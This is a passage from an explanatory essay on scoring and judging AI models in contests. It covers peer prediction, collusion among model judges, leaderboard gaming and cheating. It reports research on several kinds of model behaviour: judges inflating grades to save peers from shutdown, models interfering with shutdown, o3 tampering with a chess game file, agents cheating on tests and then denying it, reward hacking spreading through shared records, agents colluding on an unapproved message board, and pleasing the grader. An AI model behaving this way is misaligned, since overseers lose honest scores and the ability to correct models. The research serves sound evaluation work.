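None of this works if nobody ever learns whether the answer was right. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed scoring each judge against another judge's report instead, a method called peer prediction. A judge reports only what it saw, such as "good" or "bad". The organiser uses this report to predict the other judge's report, then scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule.

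Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and two judges each see its quality correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they see the same thing 68% of the time. If the first judge reports "good", the organiser predicts a 68% chance that the second will too. The first judge's log score is ln 0.68 = −0.39 if the second agrees and ln 0.32 = −1.14 if it doesn't.

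| First judge | Second judge | First judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | −0.63 |
| Reports the opposite | Honest | −0.90 |
| Always says "good" | Honest | −0.76 |
| Always says "good" | Always says "good" | −0.39 |

If the second judge is honest, the first does best by being honest too. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither judge can gain by changing its behaviour alone. But both judges get a higher reward if they always report "good", so the organiser would give its highest reward for reports that contain no information. This is also an equilibrium, because a judge that returned to honesty alone would see its reward drop from −0.39 to −0.76.

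People have found this kind of loophole in practice. Gao, Mao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly in 2014. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, the workers saw their potential earnings and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. They were truthful more often when their pay was fixed. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task took little effort and that nobody told the workers about the honest equilibrium, so the experiment may underestimate how truthful people would be under a better-explained scheme.

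### Paying nothing for empty agreement

Later methods use reports on several tasks to remove the reward for always saying the same thing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses one that gives a judge 1 point if its report matches the other judge's report on the same answer, and subtracts 1 point if it matches the other judge's report on a different answer. A judge therefore gains points on average only if the two agree more often on the same answer than across different ones.

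Two honest judges agree 68% of the time when they judge the same answer and 50% of the time when they judge different answers, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always say "good", they agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn 0. Always saying "good" is still an equilibrium, but the judges no longer have a reason to prefer it. They can still earn 0.18 by both reporting the opposite of what they see, so the organiser needs another way to tell whether their reports are reversed.

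This also solves a practical problem with the original method. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organiser had to know in advance how the judges' observations were related, which is the 68% in this example. With many similar tasks, the organiser can learn this from the reports. Alternatively, the organiser can ask each judge what it expects the others to report.

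*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a related multi-task measure to language models. The measure is the determinant of a table showing how often each combination of reports occurs. The honest judges would both say "good" 34% of the time, both say "bad" 34% of the time, and disagree in each direction 16% of the time, so the determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If both always say "good", it is 0.

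These methods assume that the tasks are similar, but a contest may include both poems and proofs. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) adapts them to different kinds of task and calculates expected payments for 204 combinations of region and type of business. These payments were higher when everyone was truthful than when everyone gave a constant or random answer.

### A weak model as the expert

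Peer prediction is more useful for AI evaluation if it can score whole written answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does this with three roles. The source is the model whose answer is scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer.

For example, the question might be which planet has the shortest day. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives a 20% chance to the target's exact answer, "Jupiter". After reading the source's explanation of why it is Jupiter, the expert gives it 60%. The source earns the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. If the source had misled the expert and lowered the probability to 10%, it would have lost 0.69.

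Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and its final score is its average score as a source. Participants earn nothing as targets, but they don't know which role they have when they answer. The method can also grade the experts' predictions with the log score, although Qiu and colleagues didn't do this in their experiments.

In their first theorem, Qiu and colleagues show that honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning that they start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since models are trained on different data.

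Their second theorem allows different priors if they come from the same population and the differences between them are bounded. With enough participants and experts, nobody can then gain more than a small amount by lying. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible answers, and neither the differences between priors nor the influence of one answer on another can change a probability by more than a factor of 2.7. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the main experiments used about four participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

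Neither theorem covers collusion between participants, and subtracting the expert's first prediction helps only if that prediction is realistic. In the example with two judges, honest judges earn 0.07 each under this formula. If both judges always say "good" and the expert knows it, they earn 0. If the expert still believes they are honest, they earn ln(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.31 each, more than four times the honest score. The theorems also concern honesty, not truth, so participants that sincerely make the same mistake can score well.

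### What happened when the models lied

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including maths, medicine and law. The questions had known answers, but the scoring method did not use them. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score then recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores were a better training signal than those of an ordinary judge with 7 billion.

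In the evaluation experiments, the researchers instructed some participants to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well each participant's score predicted whether it was honest. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. An ordinary model judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The researchers found a similar trend with a model that had become misleading through training on human approval rather than being told to deceive.

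Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for this surprising result. A strong expert can often predict the target's answer without help, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more, and the source loses more points.

The advantage disappears when a capable judge is available. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. The participants had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

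| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

The correlations are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. The largest ordinary judge did better than peer prediction, whichever expert it used. Peer prediction is therefore most attractive for models that are stronger than every trustworthy judge, but its results are also hardest to check for those models.

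The size gap isn't a reliable guide to choosing an expert either. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 80.6% of questions when the expert had 7 billion parameters and the participants had 1.5 billion. This was the best result of any pairing, although the expert was the larger model. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy scored higher on only 44.3% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so even this method needs some ground truth.

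The correlation between the scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in maths to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method can also fail when too many participants deceive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The deceivers were separately instructed to mislead and did not coordinate their answers to earn points, so the method has not been tested here against coordinated deception, which would be harder to handle.

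### A clue that both judges can see

Multi-task methods stop judges from profiting by always saying "good", but judges can still agree on something irrelevant. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays, who can look at an essay's length or count its grammatical errors instead of reading it carefully.

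Suppose half of the answers are long, and both judges rate long answers "good" and short ones "bad". They agree 100% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time across different answers, so the multi-task method gives each a reward of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest judges. Judging by length brings almost three times the reward, even if length is unrelated to quality, because both judges can identify long answers without error. This is a realistic concern for model judges, which already tend to favour longer answers.

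Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that relies only on the participants' reports and doesn't require the organiser to know how their observations are distributed. For each such method, there are situations in which honesty is not the equilibrium that rewards every participant most. If careful assessment takes effort and using the irrelevant clue doesn't, there are situations in which everyone would be better off using the clue. The organiser can't tell from the reports whether the method is rewarding careful assessment or use of the clue. The first theorem by Qiu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because in that theorem each participant has only one private answer to report or distort.

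The alternative is to check some of the reports against ground truth. In the simplest version, the organiser checks a random sample, rewards judges for correct reports in that sample and gives a fixed reward for the rest. A judge's reward then doesn't depend on what the other judges do.

Suppose a judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict on a checked answer, and careful assessment takes effort worth 0.03 points per answer. A careful judge is right 80% of the time, and a judge that relies on answer length is right 50% of the time. Careful assessment therefore earns an extra 0.3 points on average per checked answer, so it is worthwhile if the organiser checks more than 0.03 / 0.3 = 10% of answers.

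The organiser could instead use the multi-task method on the unchecked answers, hoping to need fewer checks. But this would give judges 0.32 points more for following length than for being honest, so the organiser would need to check more than 56% of the answers before both judges earned more points by being honest. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the simple version never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction methods they examined. The simple version also provides a stronger guarantee, because careful honesty is a judge's best choice whatever the others do.

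Their proof counts only the number of checks, not the total reward, and it requires evaluators whose checks are unbiased. An organiser may have no such evaluators for the hardest answers. If a judge can tell which answers are checkable, it can assess only those carefully. Although a model isn't lazy as a student might be, a limit on its reasoning could similarly lead it to rely on an obvious clue instead of assessing the answer carefully.

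An organiser can also try to stop rewarding judges for relying on a known clue. Lu and colleagues had language models predict one review of a scientific paper from another, then rewarded a review only for how much it improved the prediction beyond what the paper's abstract allowed. Reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored lower than human ones, and adjusting for the abstract increased the penalty for the AI reviews. The same method could remove the reward for agreeing about length, but only if the organiser already suspects that judges are using length.

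### Does a stated reward change what a model does?

All of these guarantees apply to participants that try to maximise their scores. A language model that has never been trained on a scoring rule may not try to, even if the rule is in its instructions.

The best evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging each other. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that evaluations state the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can work out how confident it should be before it answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with such rules. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11 (91%) confident.

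The models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty, although they often said they were unsure. Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions by applying the rule to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was therefore useful for deciding when to answer, but the model had not acted on it.

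Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that prompt wording could affect abstention far more than the reward did. In tests of 12 versions of small open models, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An organiser who saw only the high abstention rate could have wrongly concluded that the models were following the confidence threshold.

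More capable models may respond better. Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but at the two highest levels all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

Telling untrained judges about a peer-prediction formula is therefore unlikely to make them much more honest. Asking each judge for a probability and doing the calculation outside the model makes more sense. A proper score on a sample of checked answers can then show which judges to keep, whether or not the scores affect how the judges answer.

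Rewards can have more influence when models experience them. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of models checked each other's work. After repeated rewards that favoured acceptance, they came to accept work without the required evidence.

Training on rewards can have a stronger effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

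A model trained this way might respond strongly to a peer-prediction reward, but it could also learn to agree on length if that earned a higher reward than honesty. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment is encouraging, but it used one fixed set of scored answers, so the model could not try new tactics and learn which ones scored well. A developer who lets a model keep learning from such a reward would need to check it against ground truth from the start.

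## Do models go easy on one another?

The scoring methods above give a judge a reason to report honestly, but its report also affects the model it assesses. If a low score will get that model shut down, the judge may give a higher score than the work deserves. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models for this, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They define peer-preservation as behaviour that protects another model from a shutdown that would result from the user's instructions.

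### A peer that deserves to fail

A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the grading tasks in detail. In one, the judge works for a fictional company, where it marks 20 answers from another AI agent, the peer, and reports the average. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, which is 80% for factual questions. The researchers chose answers that score below the threshold. If the peer had 14 answers right, for example, the judge could save it by marking two wrong ones as correct. In another task, the judge grades the peer's finances from A to C. The figures show a loss, so the guidelines require a C, which leads to shutdown.

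The judge reads a memory file about 47 rounds of trust games that it and the peer have supposedly played, in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The file gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The games have no connection with the grading task, and nobody asks the judge to protect the peer.

As a control, the judge does the same grading with no mention of a shutdown policy. The researchers subtract the share of inflated grades in this version from the share in the shutdown version. If a judge passes the peer in 45% of runs with the policy and 15% without it, the inflation rate is 30 percentage points. The subtraction removes ordinary marking errors and general leniency from the result.

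All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers with a record of not cooperating, though they protected cooperative peers more. In other scenarios, some models interfered with the shutdown itself or behaved better when they expected monitoring. The most dramatic figures, such as the 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash that Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, come from those scenarios and don't measure score inflation. On grading, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro as the most extreme model and GPT-5.2 as moderately misleading regardless of its relationship with the peer.

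Some of this was clearly deliberate. Gemini 3 Pro, in notes it had been told nobody would monitor, invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused such tasks openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal leaves the organiser without a score, but the organiser knows it is missing.

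### The same protection for people

Other researchers later repeated the experiments with five of the models. They also found that protection increased with the quality of the relationship in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less stable. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, the results also differed from the published ones. A rate measured in one month may therefore not reliably predict how the same product will behave later.

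The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be dismissed after a low score, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. The judges evidently noticed the change, because their reports identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of runs. Across four models, the rates of protection for people and AI peers did not differ significantly. This result doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, but it makes a large difference unlikely.

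### Loyalty, harm or role-play?

Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. If models were loyal to AI systems as a group, they should protect an AI peer more than a person, but the replication gives little evidence that they do.

Some models may still favour models from their own family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether five models act with apparent concern for other models, for example by supporting an agent that expresses distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models from their own family than for others. This is only indirect evidence about grading, but it suggests that a judge could treat people and AI systems alike on average and still be more lenient towards its own family.

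A general reluctance to cause harm would explain why models also protect people and uncooperative peers. It can't be the whole explanation, because models protected good partners more than bad ones, even though shutdown is equally final for both. Safety training may have taught models too broad an idea of harm. The replication compared three stages in the training of a small model, OLMo-3-7B. Its combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3% after the first stage, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% at the end. The later stages therefore neither created nor removed the tendency in this model, although the first stage may have introduced it.

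Models may also be role-playing. A file about a faithful partner, followed by a policy that will destroy that partner, resembles the start of a rescue story. The human version has the same plot, so it can't rule out role-play. The evidence therefore counts mainly against special loyalty to AI systems. It doesn't show whether models give false grades because they are reluctant to harm or because they are role-playing, though the grade is false for the organiser either way.

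### Stakes without a relationship

A model may judge a contestant more leniently when told the consequences of its verdict, even if it has no history with that contestant. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response four times, once with no context and once with each of three statements: that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, and that high scores would lead to use by millions of people.

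Across the two safety benchmarks, the largest effect occurred when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when given no context and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to wide deployment. A judge concerned about harm to the public should have become stricter then. The result fits better with favouritism towards the contestant, or with a general tendency to soften verdicts when a prompt sounds important.

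The average effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report that judges' rates of unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the statement, but their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Each statement began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the version without context had no comparable passage, so some of the change may come from the extra text rather than the consequences.

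Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search may have failed, because its terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful content contained none of them.

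### Can a group of evaluators collude?

In these experiments, one judge acts alone. When an organiser uses several judges, they may also collude by withholding criticism, because each benefits when the others do the same. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, that organisers can prevent such collusion, even among systems much more capable than people.

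Drexler's argument depends on how the group is built. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and have information about one another's actions and their shared position. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, especially if each makes a single decision that the others can't observe. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later adaptation, adds limits on communication as another obstacle. Drexler points out that organisers also have practical reasons to build groups this way, since varied critics find more faults.

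An agreement among judges to go easy on one another is hardest to maintain when one honest critic can break it. Suppose ten judges review a flawed answer, and each has only a 10% chance of reporting the flaw. If they decide independently and one report triggers a human check, the chance of a check is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty judges, it is about 88%. Under majority voting, six silent judges out of ten would be enough to hide the flaw.

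### Shared training, repeated meetings and recognition

The calculation fails if the judges share a disposition, just as it does if their errors are correlated. If all ten stay silent on the same 90% of flawed answers, the chance that a flawed answer is checked remains 10%. The judges don't need to communicate or agree to do this, because similar training has already given them the same habit. The peer-preservation results make this objection more serious, since models from several developers protected peers without being told to.

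When two models grade each other repeatedly, leniency can benefit even a judge that optimizes only its own score. Suppose a lenient grade gives its recipient 3 points, and reporting a fault gives the grader 1 point.

| | Other model is lenient | Other model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | 0 |
| Reports | 4 | 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if they meet again with probability *p* after each round, and one report ends leniency on both sides for good, staying lenient is worth 3 / (1 − *p*) points in total, while reporting now is worth 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Staying lenient earns at least as many points once *p* reaches one third. Cahyono's pairs of models grew lenient after repeated rewards, which shows that models can learn something similar.

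Wiping the judges' memories between rounds removes the threat of retaliation, but a model trained over many repeated rounds may still be lenient out of habit, even in a single meeting. Copies of the same model have another reason to cooperate if they recognise each other, because each can predict that the other will make the same choice.

Drexler's critics extend this to very capable systems. They argue that if twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, a person shouldn't expect to design a situation in which none of them finds a way to cooperate. Each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate if it expects them to do the same. Opposed rewards may not prevent this, because two models competing for points could both prefer an outcome outside the contest, such as avoiding retraining. Developers also can't be sure that training gives a model exactly the goal they reward.

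Drexler replies that this case for collusion relies on unstated assumptions, particularly that the systems are alike and know enough about one another. On an intermediate view, Drexler's argument holds for large, varied groups, but two highly capable models in an open-ended debate would probably collude.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because they didn't give groups of judges a chance to coordinate. But they show that models differ in ways that could help an organiser. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Including a compliant model on a panel might provide an honest critic, which would help if one report were enough to trigger a check.

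### Safeguards that both sides could accept

Both sides have reason to support measures that give judges less to gain from leniency and less information with which to coordinate.

Hiding the consequences of a verdict from the judge has the best experimental support. Potter and colleagues measured score inflation by comparing judges that knew about the shutdown policy with judges that didn't, so a positive rate means that judges inflated grades less often when shutdown wasn't mentioned. A capable judge may still guess that its scores matter. Reducing the stakes has less support. In the detailed results from Gupta and colleagues, the threat of retraining lowered the rate of unsafe verdicts by an average of 2.2 points across the three judges, more than the 1.3 points for the more serious threat of permanent removal. An organiser could also divide a decision among many judges so that no single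 verdict decides the outcome for a contestant, but neither experiment tested this.

Dietrich proposes hiding model identities in TRUST, a system in which three models assess a political statement and a supervisor model combines their assessments. The supervisor's instructions currently name the model that wrote each assessment. Dietrich would remove these names and keep them in a separate record for later checks. The proposal is untested. The instructions would still include role labels such as "critical" and "charitable", which the supervisor needs. A contest usually has no such roles, so its organiser can use random labels and shuffle the order.

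Dietrich accepts that writing style might still reveal a model, but considers this unlikely in assessments of 100 to 300 words. Han and Kim's results with unnamed answers are a reason to be cautious about that claim. The replication with human employees also suggests that hiding a model's name won't remove the judge's reason to be lenient if the judge protects people as readily as AI systems. The organiser should also hide any history between the judge and the model it assesses, which the trust-score comparison supports more directly than hiding names. Using a fresh copy of the judge for each judgment, with no memory of earlier rounds, would hide that history and make retaliation harder.

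Choosing judges from different developers should reduce favouritism within a model family, which Cassel and colleagues observed in two of their five models. It is less likely to help with a tendency shared by models from many developers. Organisers therefore need to test how each judge behaves when a low score has consequences.

If any one judge could trigger a human check, it would be harder for judges to protect a contestant by all staying silent. LivingArena lets a single judge reject a question, although its experiments didn't test whether judges protect contestants. The drawback is false alarms. If each of ten independent judges wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, people will have to check about 40% of those answers.

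## How do developers and contestants game a contest?

Even strict and honest judges can produce a misleading ranking. Developers can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and models can find ways to score points without doing the task.

### Publishing the best of many entries

Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will overstate that version's quality by about 15 points on average.

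| Equal entries | Average bonus for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra entries bring most of the benefit. Unlike the duplicate entrants discussed earlier, the losing versions never appear in the ranking, so readers can't tell that the developer had several chances.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, of letting a few companies test many versions of a model privately before publishing one. The researchers, several of whom worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 and that Google had tested 10. They found no private tests by academic labs. According to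 the paper's conference version, the developer that tested 27 versions then published one model, which ranked second. Contests with model judges have the same weakness.

The entry also differed from the model that people could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

To measure the benefit of extra entries, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise, since the margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, which would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 10. A developer can still gain from such noise by publishing only the higher score.

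The two sides also disagreed about how large the benefit could be. Singh and colleagues' simulations are a weak guide, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes arrived.

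New votes reduce the bonus a version got from its early votes. Suppose that bonus is 15 points after the first 1,000 votes. If the organiser adds 2,000 new votes and pools all 3,000, the bonus falls to about 5 points. If the organiser counts only the new votes, the average bonus is zero.

### Learning what the judge likes

Versions of a model usually differ. Arena argues that a contest should help developers find the best one, and new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a real difference. But the version that voters or judges like best may not be the most capable.

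Developers with more data can learn these preferences more easily. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because many return, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

Arena complained that the paper undercounted open models, whose share Arena put at 40.9%. The paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so this part of the dispute is mostly about how to define "open".

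Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge instead of people, so the result doesn't show how much a developer could gain on the real leaderboard. But this makes the experiment more relevant to contests with model judges. Developers who know which model will judge can also practise against it on their own computers as often as they like without the organiser knowing.

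### How Arena changed its rules

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began labeling a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. A developer could still test ten versions without getting the label. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues reported that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

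By April 2026, Arena had dropped the threshold of ten. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

The more recent rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keep these safeguards and still let developers test several private versions. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it starts. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on the number of private versions a developer can test, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, so developers can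 still choose which model to release after seeing the results.

### Models that cheat by themselves

A model can also break the rules without its developer's help. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The model is outdated, but the experiment illustrates that a program can settle a game objectively only if the players can't alter its records.

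Newer models cheat too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five models that it had given cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions or looked for answers in the testing software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most models did not admit to cheating when asked.

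In December, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
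| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself.

Differences this large could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks and never cheats, while model B solves 60% and cheats on half of the rest. If the scoring program or model judge accepts the cheats, B scores 80% and ranks above A.

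### Cheating that spreads

Cheating rates measured on single models may underestimate cheating in contests where models see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and always rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

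When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The record evidently gave agents a method that worked and a sign that the system allowed it, and a rejection removes only the sign.

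In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The habit didn't carry over when the same agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. But it did carry over in a separate experiment, in which Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% broke the rule on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

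These agents were teammates, and honest work could never pass, so the rates probably overstate what would happen in a contest with sound tests. The mechanism is still relevant to contests like LivingArena, where the challenger sees the judges' earlier decisions. If the judges admit one unfair question, the record will contain both a working trick and the judges' approval of it. An organiser should delete known cheats from what contestants see, instead of just marking them as rejected.

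Agents sometimes spread such methods even when the organiser provides no shared record. Faisal describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to stay isolated. They instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Pleasing the grader

A model can also follow every rule and still aim at the judge's preferences instead of the task. The o3 experiment with broken promises showed that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial programming style choices. They led some copies of the model to believe that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks, and other copies to believe that the users did. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model followed the grader's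 supposed preference more.

In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden information in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

A model that aims to please the judge behaves just like one that aims to do the task well, except where the judge fails to reward what the organiser wants. If the judge favours long answers, for example, a judge-pleasing model that has learned this will write more, whether or not its answers improve.

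The experiment used versions of o3 without safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models do this. That rate is hard to measure because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user.

### Losing on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in an evaluation. A contest rewards it whenever a bad result now brings a larger benefit later.

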